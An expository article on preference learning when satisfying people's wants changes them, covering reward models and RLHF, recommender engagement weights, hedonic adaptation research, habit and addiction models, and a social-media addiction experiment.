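# Learning people's preferences when satisfying them changes what they want

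## What preference learning assumes about the people it learns from

Preference learning means inferring what a person wants from their choices, ratings or comparisons. Streaming services and social networks use it to pick the next song or post, and AI companies use it to train chat assistants to give answers people like. The usual methods assume that a want already exists before it is measured and stays the same while the system satisfies it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, collect evidence against this view from psychology and economics, showing that preferences shift with age, with hunger, after choosing, and even with the wording of the question. Getting what one wants can shift them too. A preference is *endogenous* when the process meant to satisfy it also helps to produce it, and a system that learns from the people it serves is likely to be part of that process.

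Hearing a song repeatedly can change how much someone wants to hear it. In *Discovery Dynamics*, Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2022) followed 125,000 users of a streaming service who had each played at least one of 124 new tracks forty times within two months of release. They treated thirty seconds of listening as a sign of interest. The chance of reaching thirty seconds rose over the first plays, peaked at around the twelfth and then fell slowly, from roughly 80% at the peak to 75% at the fortieth play on their fitted curve. For classic rock albums such as *Nevermind*, which most listeners already knew, the chance declined slowly from the start. The five-point drop for new tracks is small, but it probably understates how fast an ordinary listener gets bored, because the sample consisted mostly of fans, and people who tired of a song early would rarely have reached forty plays.

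Suppose one such listener plays a song every day, and the app responds by putting it in every mix until the listener starts to skip it. The app has to learn from someone who liked the song in the first week, didn't want to hear it by the sixth, and might well like it again after a month's rest. The app's own playlists also caused some of the boredom, so the skips reflect the app's choices as well as the listener's taste.

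### From choices to a reward model

Preference learning relies on what people do or what they say. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) calls preferences inferred from behaviour *revealed* and those people report when asked *stated*. Interpreting either kind requires assumptions, because people misreport what they want and also choose badly. The paper cites a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that observation alone cannot determine both what a person wants and how rationally they pursue it, so whoever builds the system has to assume something about one to learn the other. Pooling choices from different days also assumes that the person's preferences stayed the same.

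Stated preferences come as ratings (four stars out of five) or as comparisons (this answer is better than that one). Common practice in training language models is to use comparisons, according to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject. The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every item a hidden score, or reward, r, and makes the chance of preferring A to B depend only on the gap between the two scores:

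P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If song A has a reward of 2 and song B a reward of 1, the gap is 1 and the listener should pick A about 73% of the time. Equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that economists call this formula the binary logit model of choice.

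Adding ten to both scores leaves the 73% unchanged, because only the gap between them matters. This is harmless for ranking songs. But if every song pleases a listener less than it did a year ago, by the same amount, their comparisons won't show the change.

A *reward model* extends the scores to items that nobody has compared. For text, engineers usually take a language model and add a small layer that outputs a single number for each prompt and answer. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). A pair's loss is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen answer 1 point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point lower, and training makes a stronger correction in the second case.

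The function r takes only a prompt and an answer as input, so it cannot account for the date or for what the rater has already read that day. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Right Now, Wrong Then* that the Bradley–Terry model, as normally used, assumes that preferences are stationary and so treats a real change over time as label noise. If a listener picks song A nine times in ten in January and one time in ten in March, and the two months supply equal numbers of choices, the model represents the listener as indifferent throughout. Lambert notes that a rater's preferences may also change while they work through a long run of examples, though the method treats each judgement as independent of the one before.

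### From a reward model to a policy

Lambert describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in three steps. Engineers train a language model to follow instructions, collect human comparisons and fit a reward model to them, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score well on the reward model. For the second step, OpenAI used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts when it trained InstructGPT, whose methods it later reused for ChatGPT. The third step maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. A constant, β, sets the weight of the penalty. During this step, the reward model scores answers in place of the human raters, based on the preferences they expressed when they made the comparisons.

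Behind this lies a more general description of sequential choice, the *Markov decision process*. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the standard definition. There is a set of states S and a set of actions A; a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′; and a reward function R(s, a, s′), which scores each such step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward over a horizon of H steps:

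maximise E[ R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H) ]

Lambert uses a thermostat as an illustration. The state is the temperature of the room, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. The heater changes the room's temperature but not the target. A person who has spent a winter at 70 might come to want 72, but the definition cannot represent that change because the same reward function R applies at every step.

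RLHF for language models is usually narrower still. The episode consists of one prompt from a dataset, one answer and one score, and the answer has no effect on which prompt comes next. So there is no later moment in the problem at which the reader of the answer could have turned into a somewhat different reader. (Engineers can model a conversation of several turns as a longer episode, and sometimes do.)

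The ordinary framework can still handle boredom with a song well if the state includes the listening history and R assigns less reward to the fortieth play than to the twelfth. This approach runs into trouble when people come to disagree with their earlier selves about what was worth having. Carroll and colleagues observe that including a person's changing outlook in the state leaves open which outlook to use for scoring, so they propose a version of the process in which the reward function itself can change.

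### From clicks to a ranking

Most recommender systems learn from people's behaviour without having them compare items. *Agentic AI* (2026) traces how platforms came to rely on signals such as how long someone lingers on an item, whether they finish it and whether they share it. These signals are far more plentiful than ratings, and they record what people do rather than what they say they do.

X (formerly Twitter) is the easiest case to inspect because the company has published its code. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, describes a version that uses a user's past engagement to predict the chance of fifteen different reactions to each candidate post, from liking and replying to blocking the author. The post's score is a weighted sum of those chances. In the 2023 system, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster* (2026), a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like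 0.5. If a post had a 2% chance of a reply, a 1% chance of a repost and a 10% chance of a like, those three terms would add up to 0.33, and the reply would supply 0.27 of that despite being a fifth as likely as the like. In August 2026 X published new weights that cut the reply to 5.0. Although the chances are estimated from data about users, the company sets the weights and so decides which reactions count as getting what one wants.

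Such a system responds to changing tastes because it reads the user's recent history, so its predictions change when the user's behaviour does. But it still assumes a fixed preference when it scores a post. It treats each reaction as evidence about the user, and the weighted sum has no term for how seeing the post will affect the user's tastes next month.

### Five changes that look alike

When someone's behaviour shifts, at least five different things may have happened to them. The examples in the table are invented.

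| Process | What changes | A listener's history | What would give it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satiation | The appeal of something just consumed falls for a while | Skips a favourite song after forty plays | A few weeks' rest restores the appeal |
| Hedonic adaptation | The pleasure or pain of a lasting change in circumstances fades | Loves an ad-free subscription in week one, barely notices it by month three | Repeated questions about enjoyment show a fade while the circumstances stay the same |
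| Habit formation | Past consumption raises the desire for more | Opens the app more often each month | The pull weakens with time away |
| Rising aspirations | The reference level, the standard set by past experience, goes up | Gives three stars to a playlist that would have earned four last year | Enjoyment in the moment holds steady while the rating falls |
| New information | Beliefs change and tastes do not | Drops a health podcast on learning that its advice is false | Showing that the report was mistaken brings the listener back |

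In a log of plays and ratings, four of these can all appear as a skip or a lower score. Habit has the opposite effect and can be mistaken for growing affection. The evidence in the last column mostly comes from deliberate steps, such as imposing a pause or asking separately about enjoyment, so an ordinary log contains little of it.

The right response differs from case to case. Satiation is the easiest to handle because it depends on the time since the last play, which the log records. Spotify's *Shuffle* (2025) describes one correction, in which the app generates several random orders of a playlist and scores each for freshness, based on how recently the listener heard the songs. Sguerra and colleagues list several recommender designs that take boredom into account. Engineers have dealt with the kind of preference change that can be tracked through recorded dates, so the complaint that they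 have overlooked changing preferences is too broad.

Habit is a harder case because the usual measures of success count it as a gain. *Gryphon-v2* (2026), a report on a new recommender at a large music service, lists a 15% rise in "Repeat" commands among the improvements. Some of those repeats surely reflect pleasure, but others may be early plays of a song the listener will soon tire of, and the total doesn't separate the two.

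The rise in the song curve over the first dozen plays has two possible explanations. One is the *mere exposure effect*, long known to psychologists, in which familiarity itself increases liking, so the plays change the listener's taste. The other is that the listener is finding out what is in the song, so the taste was there all along and only the information is new. The distinction doesn't matter for predicting the next play, but it does matter for judging whether the service satisfied a preference or created one.

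### Changes that would have happened anyway

For all five, we can also ask whether the system caused the change. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that adolescents give unusual weight to novelty and the approval of their peers, while older adults care more about close relationships, so a user's tastes will change between fifteen and twenty-five whatever a platform recommends. Other changes come from interacting with the system. After making a choice, people often value the option they chose more and the one they rejected less, mainly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Asking a rater which of two middling answers is better could therefore help create the preference that the rater then reports.

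The system's influence is the difference between what a person wants now and what they would have wanted if the system had acted differently. In the song example, the app caused the listener's boredom if its autoplay queue picked the track all forty times, but not if the listener did, and the skips look the same in both cases. Only one of the two histories happens to a given person, so measuring the difference takes a randomised experiment, which can estimate the average outcome of the other history.

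Companies run such experiments all the time, though rarely for this purpose. The trial in *Gryphon-v2* gave 8% of eligible listeners the new recommender and another 8% the old one, and its main outcome was the number of people who listened for at least seven minutes a day. This is a sound way to find out which system gets more listening, but it cannot show what either system did to anyone's taste in music, because both groups had a recommender and the trial measured use.

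In 2022, Franklin and colleagues called for a research programme named Preference Science to fill this gap. They argue that designers who steer people's choices tend to defend the practice by saying it changes only behaviour, and that this defence fails if behaviour then changes preferences. In their framework, preferences depend on what people have done, what they find easy, and the surroundings in which they choose. They want controlled experiments that vary these factors and measure preference as the main outcome, along with simulations. They also want research inside the companies that hold the data, under ethical and legal rules made for the purpose.

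Franklin and colleagues also want the programme to record what people think of the changes in their preferences. A *meta-preference* is a preference about which preferences to have. People also have views on how their preferences should form. Someone might be glad to acquire a taste for opera by going to the opera, but object strongly to getting it from subliminal messages. Under the account of autonomy that Franklin and colleagues use, learning and deliberate work on one's own character are acceptable ways to form preferences, but manipulation and induced addiction are not.

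The weak point is their definition of a preference as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that brings about liking or disliking. It includes beliefs about consequences, so by their account the listener who dropped the health podcast has changed preferences. That breadth suits a research programme on influence, since a platform can move people with a false belief as easily as with a habit. But an experimenter who adopts the definition must still measure beliefs separately to tell whether a shift in the results reflects a change in belief or in something else, such as habit.

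## Hedonic adaptation: why satisfaction fades

Someone who moves into a flat with a sea view may be delighted for the first month and hardly look out of the window a year later, though the view is the same. This fading of satisfaction is called hedonic adaptation. In 1971 the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell argued that people adapt to nearly everything. They called this the *hedonic treadmill*, because a person who keeps gaining things ends up no happier than before. Later research has found that people do adapt to many changes, but never fully get used to some others.

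### The reference-level model

In the simplest model, satisfaction is what a person gets, x, minus the reference level, R, that past experience has set. After each period the reference level closes a fraction α of the gap:

satisfaction in period t = xₜ − Rₜ

Rₜ₊₁ = Rₜ + α(xₜ − Rₜ)

Suppose someone used to getting 10 starts getting 14, and α is 0.5. In the first period the reference level is still 10, so satisfaction is 4. The reference level then rises to 12, 13 and 13.5, and satisfaction falls to 2, 1 and 0.5. Total satisfaction approaches 8, which is the gain divided by α. The first four periods account for 7.5, so the total is almost the same whether the gain lasts five periods or fifty. If the person later drops back to 10, disappointments of −4, −2, −1 and so on cancel the earlier pleasure. To hold satisfaction steady at 2, the person would have to get 1 more each period than in the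 one before.

*Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* (Luhmann and Intelisano, 2018) traces the idea of hedonic adaptation to Harry Helson's work on perception in the 1940s. For example, an object feels heavy to someone who has been lifting light ones. Brickman and Campbell applied this to happiness and concluded that "the happiest adult is one who had a moderately unhappy childhood", because a low reference level makes later life look good.

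In 1999 Shane Frederick and George Loewenstein gave some experiences a fixed value, c, that does not depend on what came before. If c is 1 in the example above, satisfaction falls from 5 to 3, 2 and 1.5 and settles at 1, so adaptation is only partial. They also distinguished a shift in the reference level from *desensitisation*, in which a person responds less to any difference. Someone whose reference level has moved from 10 to 14 enjoys a rise to 16 as much as they once would have enjoyed a rise to 12, while a desensitised person enjoys it less. Only a new change can distinguish the two, because satisfaction fades either way when circumstances stay constant.

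### Lottery winners and accident victims

Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman reported the best-known test of the hedonic treadmill in *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978). They compared 22 major lottery winners with 22 controls who had not won and 29 people paralysed in accidents. The winners were no happier than the controls, and they took significantly less pleasure in a series of everyday events.

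The paralysed group in the study was significantly less happy than the controls, although people often cite the study as evidence that paralysis makes no lasting difference to happiness. Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006), in *Beyond the hedonic treadmill*, used the original data to calculate a gap of about 0.75 standard deviations, which most psychologists would call large. If happiness follows a bell curve, the average paralysed participant was less happy than about 77% of the controls. Readers were surprised that the accident victims still scored above the midpoint of the scale, but most people do. In the World Values Survey, 80% of respondents called themselves very or quite happy, so a person can lose a great deal of happiness and stay above the midpoint.

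The result for the winners is weak because the sample was small. With 22 people in each group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is at least about 0.85 standard deviations. The researchers also met the winners and accident victims only after the event, so they could not check how happy either group had been before.

### Following people through events

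Panel surveys avoid both problems. They ask thousands of people the same questions year after year, so when some of those people marry, lose a job or become disabled, researchers can compare each person's answers from before and after. Richard Lucas, who ran many of these comparisons with colleagues, reviewed the results in *Adaptation and the set-point model of subjective well-being* (2007). The table combines findings that Diener and colleagues report, mostly from a large German panel, with the timing for marriage from the Association for Psychological Science's *New Study Reports on the State of Human Happiness*.

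| Event | Life satisfaction afterwards, on average | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Marriage | Rises around the wedding and returns to its earlier level within a couple of years | Complete |
| Death of a spouse | Recovers most of its fall over about eight years | Partial |
| Divorce | Stays lower for years | Incomplete |
| Layoff | Stays lower, even after people find new work | Incomplete |
| Disability | Falls and hardly recovers over the next seven years | Little or none |

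The reference-level model fits the widows and widowers fairly well. If α is 0.25 a year, 10% of the original shock remains after eight years. The model fits disability much less well. In two nationally representative panels, people certified as fully disabled reported life satisfaction 1.20 standard deviations below their own earlier level. This may be partly because a disability brings new losses each year, so the person is adapting to circumstances that keep getting worse. But the simple version of the treadmill, in which everyone soon returns to where they started, can't be right.

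Changes in satisfaction after marriage also varied widely between people, almost as much as satisfaction itself had varied beforehand. People who reacted most positively to their wedding tended to remain above their earlier level many years later. Others became permanently less satisfied, and the two groups roughly cancelled out. Adaptation was therefore complete on average, but not for many of the individuals. Somewhat to the researchers' surprise, people who had been less satisfied before marrying gained more in the long run, perhaps because the happiest already had plenty of support from others.

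Diener and colleagues used results like these to propose five revisions to the treadmill theory:

- People return to a level that is usually positive, not neutral.
- That level differs between people, partly for inherited reasons. Identical twins raised apart resemble each other in well-being much more than fraternal twins raised apart.
- Well-being has several parts, and they can move separately. Over eight years in an Australian panel, changes in satisfaction with work and with marriage had a correlation of only 0.48.
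- Long-run levels can change. Over 17 years, 24% of the German respondents ended up significantly above or below where they had begun, and 9% moved by about two standard deviations or more.
- People adapt to the same event at different speeds and to different extents.

In the model, c is positive for most people and can change during a person's life, and α varies with the person and the event.

It is still unclear why some events have lasting effects on satisfaction and others don't. Sprangers and Schwartz (2008), in *Reflections on changeability versus stability of health-related quality of life*, describe a proposal by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues that a circumstance affects well-being only while it draws attention. Attention fades once the circumstance is no longer new or the person has found a satisfactory explanation for it. This accounts for the sea view, and perhaps for chronic pain,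 which is hard to ignore. It accounts less well for people who have found work again but are still less satisfied than before the layoff.

### Money that people keep

The best lottery study suggests that the effects of good changes can last, although marriage might suggest that only the effects of bad ones do. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw and received 3,362 responses. They compared players only within groups where chance alone had decided the size of each prize. They published their analysis plan before seeing any answers, and the invitation letter did not mention lotteries.

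Each $100,000 won, after tax, raised overall life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations. That is about 0.07 points on the survey's 0-to-10 scale, so a prize of $400,000 would add roughly 0.3. This effect is far too small for the 1978 study to have detected, but the researchers found no sign that it shrank with time since the win. In the simple model with an α of 0.5 a year, only 3% of the initial pleasure would remain after five years.

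Satisfaction with personal finances rose by 0.067 standard deviations per $100,000 and seems to explain most of the overall gain. The estimates for happiness (0.016) and mental health (0.013) were smaller, and neither was statistically significant. So the money lastingly improved winners' opinion of their lives, but there is much less evidence that it made them feel better from day to day.

Because the survey began five years after the win, it can't rule out a large early thrill that had already worn off. The winners also still had much of the money. Earlier work on the same lotteries found that winners spent it slowly and were still detectably wealthier more than a decade later.

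### Fading over hours and weeks

Feelings often recover much faster than judgements about life as a whole. Diener and colleagues cite a 1982 study of people with spinal cord injuries, who had strong negative emotions a week after the accident. Two months later, happiness was their strongest emotion. This is compatible with the lasting effects found in the panel studies of disability, since a person can feel happy most of the time and still judge that their life has got worse.

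Whole populations can show a similar rebound. Greyling and Rossouw (2024), in *Reactions to macro-level shocks and re-examination of adaptation theory using Big Data*, scored the mood of tweets from ten countries around the first COVID-19 lockdowns and the invasion of Ukraine. Happiness fell after both events and returned to its earlier level within two to three weeks. They treat this as evidence for adaptation, but it is weaker evidence than a panel study would give, because the scores don't follow the same people over time. The mood of a country's tweets can also recover simply because users move on to other subjects.

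Luhmann and Intelisano describe a theory that covers shorter periods, the *opponent-process theory* that Richard Solomon and John Corbit proposed in 1974. Pleasure peaks soon after something good begins, then settles at a lower level that is still above neutral. When the good thing ends, an opposite reaction sets in and slowly wears off. A couple on an early date are thrilled to meet, content a few hours later, and miserable on parting. A researcher who measured their mood only once could record any of these feelings, depending on when the measurement was taken.

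The reference-level model also predicts a dip when a good thing ends, but there the dip comes from a raised standard. In Solomon and Corbit's theory, the baseline doesn't change, and the dip is an automatic bodily response.

Boredom with a song needs yet another explanation. In the reference-level model, a break restores the pleasure only by lowering the reference level, and the person feels disappointed during the break. Over any stretch of time, total satisfaction equals the change in the reference level divided by α, so breaks can't raise the total. But a listener who rests a favourite track for a month doesn't usually spend the month feeling deprived, which is a good reason to treat satiation as a separate process. The streaming data that Sguerra and colleagues collected can't be used to test this, because they record listening and not enjoyment.

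### Do the feelings fade, or only the answers?

Nearly all this evidence comes from people rating themselves on a scale, and they may change how they use it. Suppose a newlywed answers 8 and, three years later, answers 7. They may feel as good as before but now have a higher standard for an 8, in which case the reference level has affected their answer but not how they feel.

This objection weakens claims of complete adaptation more than claims of incomplete adaptation. If lottery winners had raised their standards, their answers would understate their gain, yet the Swedish survey still found one. Similarly, if disabled people had lowered their standards, their true loss would be larger than the one they reported. Rescaling also can't be universal, because reported satisfaction would then have recovered after a disability. It could still explain the results for marriage, where reported satisfaction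 does return to its old level.

Lindqvist and colleagues tested a related worry, that the step from 3 to 4 might be larger than the step from 7 to 8. They found that only an extreme stretching of the bottom of the scale would remove the effect on life satisfaction. This addresses unequal steps, but it does not show that winners and non-winners mean the same thing by a 7.

Measures that don't use a scale provide better evidence. In earlier work, the same researchers found that lottery wealth reduced people's use of prescribed mental health drugs by 0.023 standard deviations, compared with a 0.013 improvement in reported mental health, measured on a comparable basis. Sprangers and Schwartz recommend asking people how they feel at random moments, or having them reconstruct the previous day episode by episode. A patient may say that life is very good despite chemotherapy and also that yesterday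 was awful. Reports about particular moments or days still require a scale, but they leave less room for people's overall judgment of their lives.

### Why a mind might adapt

One long-standing explanation is that a mind that stops responding to constant conditions has more attention for new ones, which are more likely to need a response. In 2007, the economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker gave a more precise argument, which assumes that happiness has upper and lower limits and that people cannot feel very small differences in it.

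Suppose happiness runs from 0 to 10 and a person cannot feel a difference of less than 1. If that scale has to cover every harvest from 0 to 1,000 kilos, two plans that would yield 510 and 540 kilos feel the same. If it covers only 450 to 550 kilos, the plans differ by 3 points and the farmer can choose the better one. But this narrower scale is useful only while harvests stay near 500 kilos. When harvests improve, the scale has to move up, and a harvest that once felt excellent then feels ordinary. According to this argument, natural selection favours happiness that depends on expectations because it leads to better choices, even though it makes lasting contentment harder.

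Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, propose an advantage that does not depend on such limits. They simulated learners that find out by trial and error which actions pay off, and gave them this reward function:

f = w₁·r + w₂·(r − Q(s, a)) + w₃·(r − ρ)

Here r is the actual reward, such as finding food. Q(s, a) is the learner's current estimate of the value of taking action a in state s, so the second term falls as the learner comes to expect more. The third term compares the reward with an aspiration level, ρ. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each term counts. To choose the weights and ρ, the researchers searched for the values that led learners to collect the most actual reward. They treated f as the learner's momentary happiness.

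Most tests used a grid with walls, where one square held food worth 1 and a few others held poison worth −1. The table gives the average reward that the best learner of each kind collected over its lifetime. The first three worlds were 7 squares by 7.

| World | Reward only | Expectations only | Comparison only | Expectations and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays put and the learner can stay with it | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
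| Learner lands on a random square after each meal | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| As in the second row, but 13 squares by 13 | Low | Low | 103 | 130 |

Comparison helps because it makes the learner explore. With an aspiration level of 0.95, an empty square gives a reward of −0.95, so the learner comes to rate visited squares below unvisited ones. A learner that receives only the actual reward gets 0 from every empty square and moves at random until it finds the food.

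Low satisfaction also makes it easier for a learner to leave when the food moves. A learner that receives a reward of 1 at every step beside the food, and discounts each future step by 1%, comes to value that square at 100, so it takes a long time to give up on the square after the food has gone. With the aspiration level at 0.95, the reward is only 0.05 a step and the value settles at 5, so the learner leaves sooner. Adding expectations lowers the value to about 1, and the learner leaves even sooner.

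Dissatisfaction did not always help the learners. In the large grid, some learners driven only by comparison began to avoid the food, because each meal sent them back to squares they had come to rate very badly. In another test, learners chose repeatedly among ten options with uncertain rewards. When the options were nearly equal, comparison made the learners less happy without increasing their rewards. When the rewards kept drifting, the most successful learner had an aspiration level that rose at every step. It collected more rewards than the others but enjoyed them less and less, a split between wanting and liking that also appears in addiction.

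These simulations support comparison more strongly than adaptation. In the grid tests, the aspiration level was nearly always fixed, whereas the reference level in the basic model adjusts to experience. The expectations term is the closest counterpart to that model. On its own, it made little difference when the food stayed in place but a large difference when the food moved, which suggests that getting used to things is useful mainly in a changing world.

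The unhappiness is also partly built in, because f subtracts the aspiration level from every reward. The learners without comparison were also poor explorers to begin with. In a test with ten options and stable payouts, a standard algorithm that tracks its own uncertainty earned 4,876 without an aspiration level, while the best learner that used comparison earned 4,796.

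## Habit formation and addiction: why consumption raises demand

Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014) argue in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* that nearly every reward becomes less effective when it comes often, and that this happens fastest with weak rewards, such as a light that an animal can switch on. Yet some people smoke more each year, or open an app more often each month. Economists and neuroscientists have both tried to explain this habit formation, but they disagree about whether people's tastes have changed and whether those who consume more get more satisfaction from it.

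### The consumption stock

The usual economic model sums up a person's history in one number, the consumption stock, S. A fraction δ of the stock disappears each period, and whatever the person consumes, c, is added to it:

next S = (1 − δ)S + c

If δ is 0.5, someone who starts from nothing and consumes 1 unit every period builds up a stock of 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and so on towards 2. If they stop, half of the stock disappears each period.

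Utility depends on both c and S. The stock can make life better or worse at any given level of consumption, as with a smoker's damaged lungs or a music lover's trained ear. It can also change how much one more unit is worth. A habit forms when a larger stock makes the next unit more valuable. For example, suppose that δ is 0.5 and

u = (1 + 0.3S)c − c²/2 − 0.8S

Each unit of stock adds 0.3 to the value of every unit consumed and causes 0.8 units of harm. The middle term makes each additional unit consumed in the same period worth less than the last. A *myopic* consumer ignores the effect on the stock and picks the c that gives the highest utility now, which is c = 1 + 0.3S.

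| Period | Stock | Consumption | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 0.045 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.54 | −0.254 |
| 4 | 2.44 | 1.73 | −0.452 |
| Eventually | 5.00 | 2.50 | −0.875 |

Consumption rises to two and a half times its starting level while utility falls from 0.5 to −0.875. Someone who saw only the consumption column would probably conclude that the consumer liked the product more and more. Satisfaction also fades in the reference-level model, but an extra unit never becomes more valuable.

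The myopic consumer never quits, because quitting hurts at first. With a stock of 5, consuming nothing gives a utility of −4 for that period. The stock then halves each period, so the losses are 4, 2, 1 and so on, totalling at most 8. Someone who keeps consuming loses 0.875 every period, so by the tenth period they would have been better off quitting.

### Addicts who look ahead

Robert Pollak modeled habit formation in 1970 with a myopic consumer of this kind. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, assumed instead that people foresee how today's consumption will affect them later and plan their whole lives accordingly. For such a person, the full price of a cigarette is the shop price plus the value of the future harm it does.

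In the example above, the first unit is worth about 1. It adds 1 to the next period's stock, 0.5 to the one after, and so on. If the consumer gives each period 80% of the weight of the one before, the future harm comes to 1.07, and they never start. If the weight is only 50%, the harm comes to 0.53. This consumer starts, and settles at 2.33 units with a utility of −0.86, almost the same as the myopic consumer. Unlike the myopic consumer, they foresaw this outcome and thought the early pleasure was worth it. Becker and Murphy conclude more generally that people who discount the future heavily are more likely to become addicted to harmful goods.

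Looking ahead also makes the condition for a habit stricter. A myopic person needs only a stock that raises the value of the next unit. For a forward-looking person, a larger stock may also raise the full price, if each further unit of stock does more harm than the last. Leaving aside effects on earnings, past consumption raises present consumption only if

(σ + 2δ) × u_cS > −u_SS

Here σ is the rate at which the person discounts the future. The term u_cS is how much a unit of stock raises the value of an extra unit of consumption (0.3 in the example), and −u_SS measures how quickly the harm from each additional unit of stock grows as the stock rises. In the example each unit of stock does the same harm, so the right-hand side is zero and the condition holds.

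When the link between past and present consumption is strong, there can be a tipping point. Above it, consumption keeps growing, perhaps to a high stable level, and below it, consumption falls to zero. This would explain why few people smoke just a little, and why quitting a strong addiction usually means stopping abruptly. It also means a temporary shock can have lasting effects. Becker and Murphy give the example of American soldiers who became addicted to drugs in Vietnam. Most stopped after coming home, but many didn't.

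If a price rise is announced in advance, a forward-looking addict should cut down immediately, because a smaller habit will cost less to maintain after the rise. A myopic addict should wait until the price goes up. As evidence of foresight, Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that American cigarette consumption per person fell by 34% in the eleven years after the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and health. That fall is hard to reconcile with complete indifference to the future. But someone can worry about getting cancer in twenty years and still fail to consider how much smoking today will increase their craving next month.

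In *A Theory of Natural Addiction*, Smith and Tasnádi (2005) offer a biological basis for these models. They specify conditions under which forming a habit is optimal, and find support in research on how opiates act on the mammalian brain. Their review also supports a role for cues and self-control, whereas Becker and Murphy argued that weak will isn't needed to explain why addicts quit abruptly.

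### Do tastes change, or only the stock?

In the models of Pollak and of Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (1971), habit changes a person's tastes. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) argue that tastes stay the same and only the stock changes. On their account, a music lover wants appreciation, which takes time and skill to produce. Listening builds the skill, and the person then consumes more appreciation because it takes less time to produce.

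With heroin, by contrast, each use leaves the user less able to produce euphoria the next time, though their taste for euphoria stays the same. If they are unwilling to give up much euphoria as it becomes harder to produce, they take more and more heroin and still end up with less euphoria.

Stigler and Becker accept that nobody can prove such a thesis directly. They defend it as more useful, because an economist who attributes a change in behaviour to a change in taste tends to stop looking for other causes. The dispute is then partly a matter of definition, because almost any change in behaviour will fit fixed tastes if the economist can add a suitable stock to the utility function. The rule c = 1 + 0.3S describes the same purchases whether we say tastes are fixed or changing.

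The two views have different implications for welfare. If tastes are fixed, one utility function applies throughout the person's life, and the myopic consumer in the example is worse off at −0.875 than at 0.5. If tastes change, the new user and the habitual user judge by different standards. The new user, with no stock, prefers 1 unit to 2.5 (0.5 against −0.625), while the habitual user, with a stock of 5, prefers 2.5 units to 1 (−0.875 against −2). Each is right by their own tastes, so comparing the two requires a further standard.

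Stigler and Becker also conclude that a heroin user who accurately foresaw the consequences would be worse off if someone stopped them from using it. Critics objected that real addicts are often miserable. Becker and Murphy reply that people often become addicted because an event such as a death or divorce has already made them unhappy, and that they would be unhappier still without the drug. This reply is consistent, but it assumes that people foresaw what the habit would do to them.

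### Underestimating how far tastes will move

In 2003 George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin proposed that people make a systematic mistake here, which they called *projection bias*. People understand that their tastes will change, but underestimate by how much, because they project their present tastes onto the future. In the consumption-stock model, they judge future consumption by a weighted average:

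judged utility = α × u(c, S now) + (1 − α) × u(c, S later)

If α is 0, the person predicts their future habits accurately. If α is 1, they choose as though their habits would never change. In the earlier example, a non-user who built up a stock of 5 would want 2.5 units. Beforehand, they would predict 1.75 with an α of 0.5, and 1 with an α of 1. In both cases they would also underestimate the harm the stock would do.

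Studies outside addiction have found behaviour that fits this. For example, people are more likely to buy a convertible on a sunny day, although they will own the car in all weathers. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, point out that these buyers may have false beliefs about the future, or may know what it will be like but fail to take it into account. Their experiment on social media helps to separate these two explanations.

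### The "Digital Addiction" experiment

The experiment ran from March to July 2020. The researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not reveal the subject. Participants installed an Android app, Phone Dashboard, which checked every five seconds which app was on the screen. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, participants averaged 153 minutes a day on these six, which the researchers call social media, although 44 of those minutes were spent on browsers.

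The experiment assigned two treatments at random, independently of each other. A quarter of participants could earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks, up to $150. They learned about this bonus three weeks before it began. The other treatment gave 60% of participants a feature that let them set daily time limits on their apps. Phone Dashboard shut down any app that reached its limit. Some participants could override the limit at once, while others had to wait up to 20 minutes or could not override it at all.

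The bonus cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, while it was running. The bonus group still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the others in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Using the apps less for a while had reduced people's desire to use them, as the consumption-stock model predicts.

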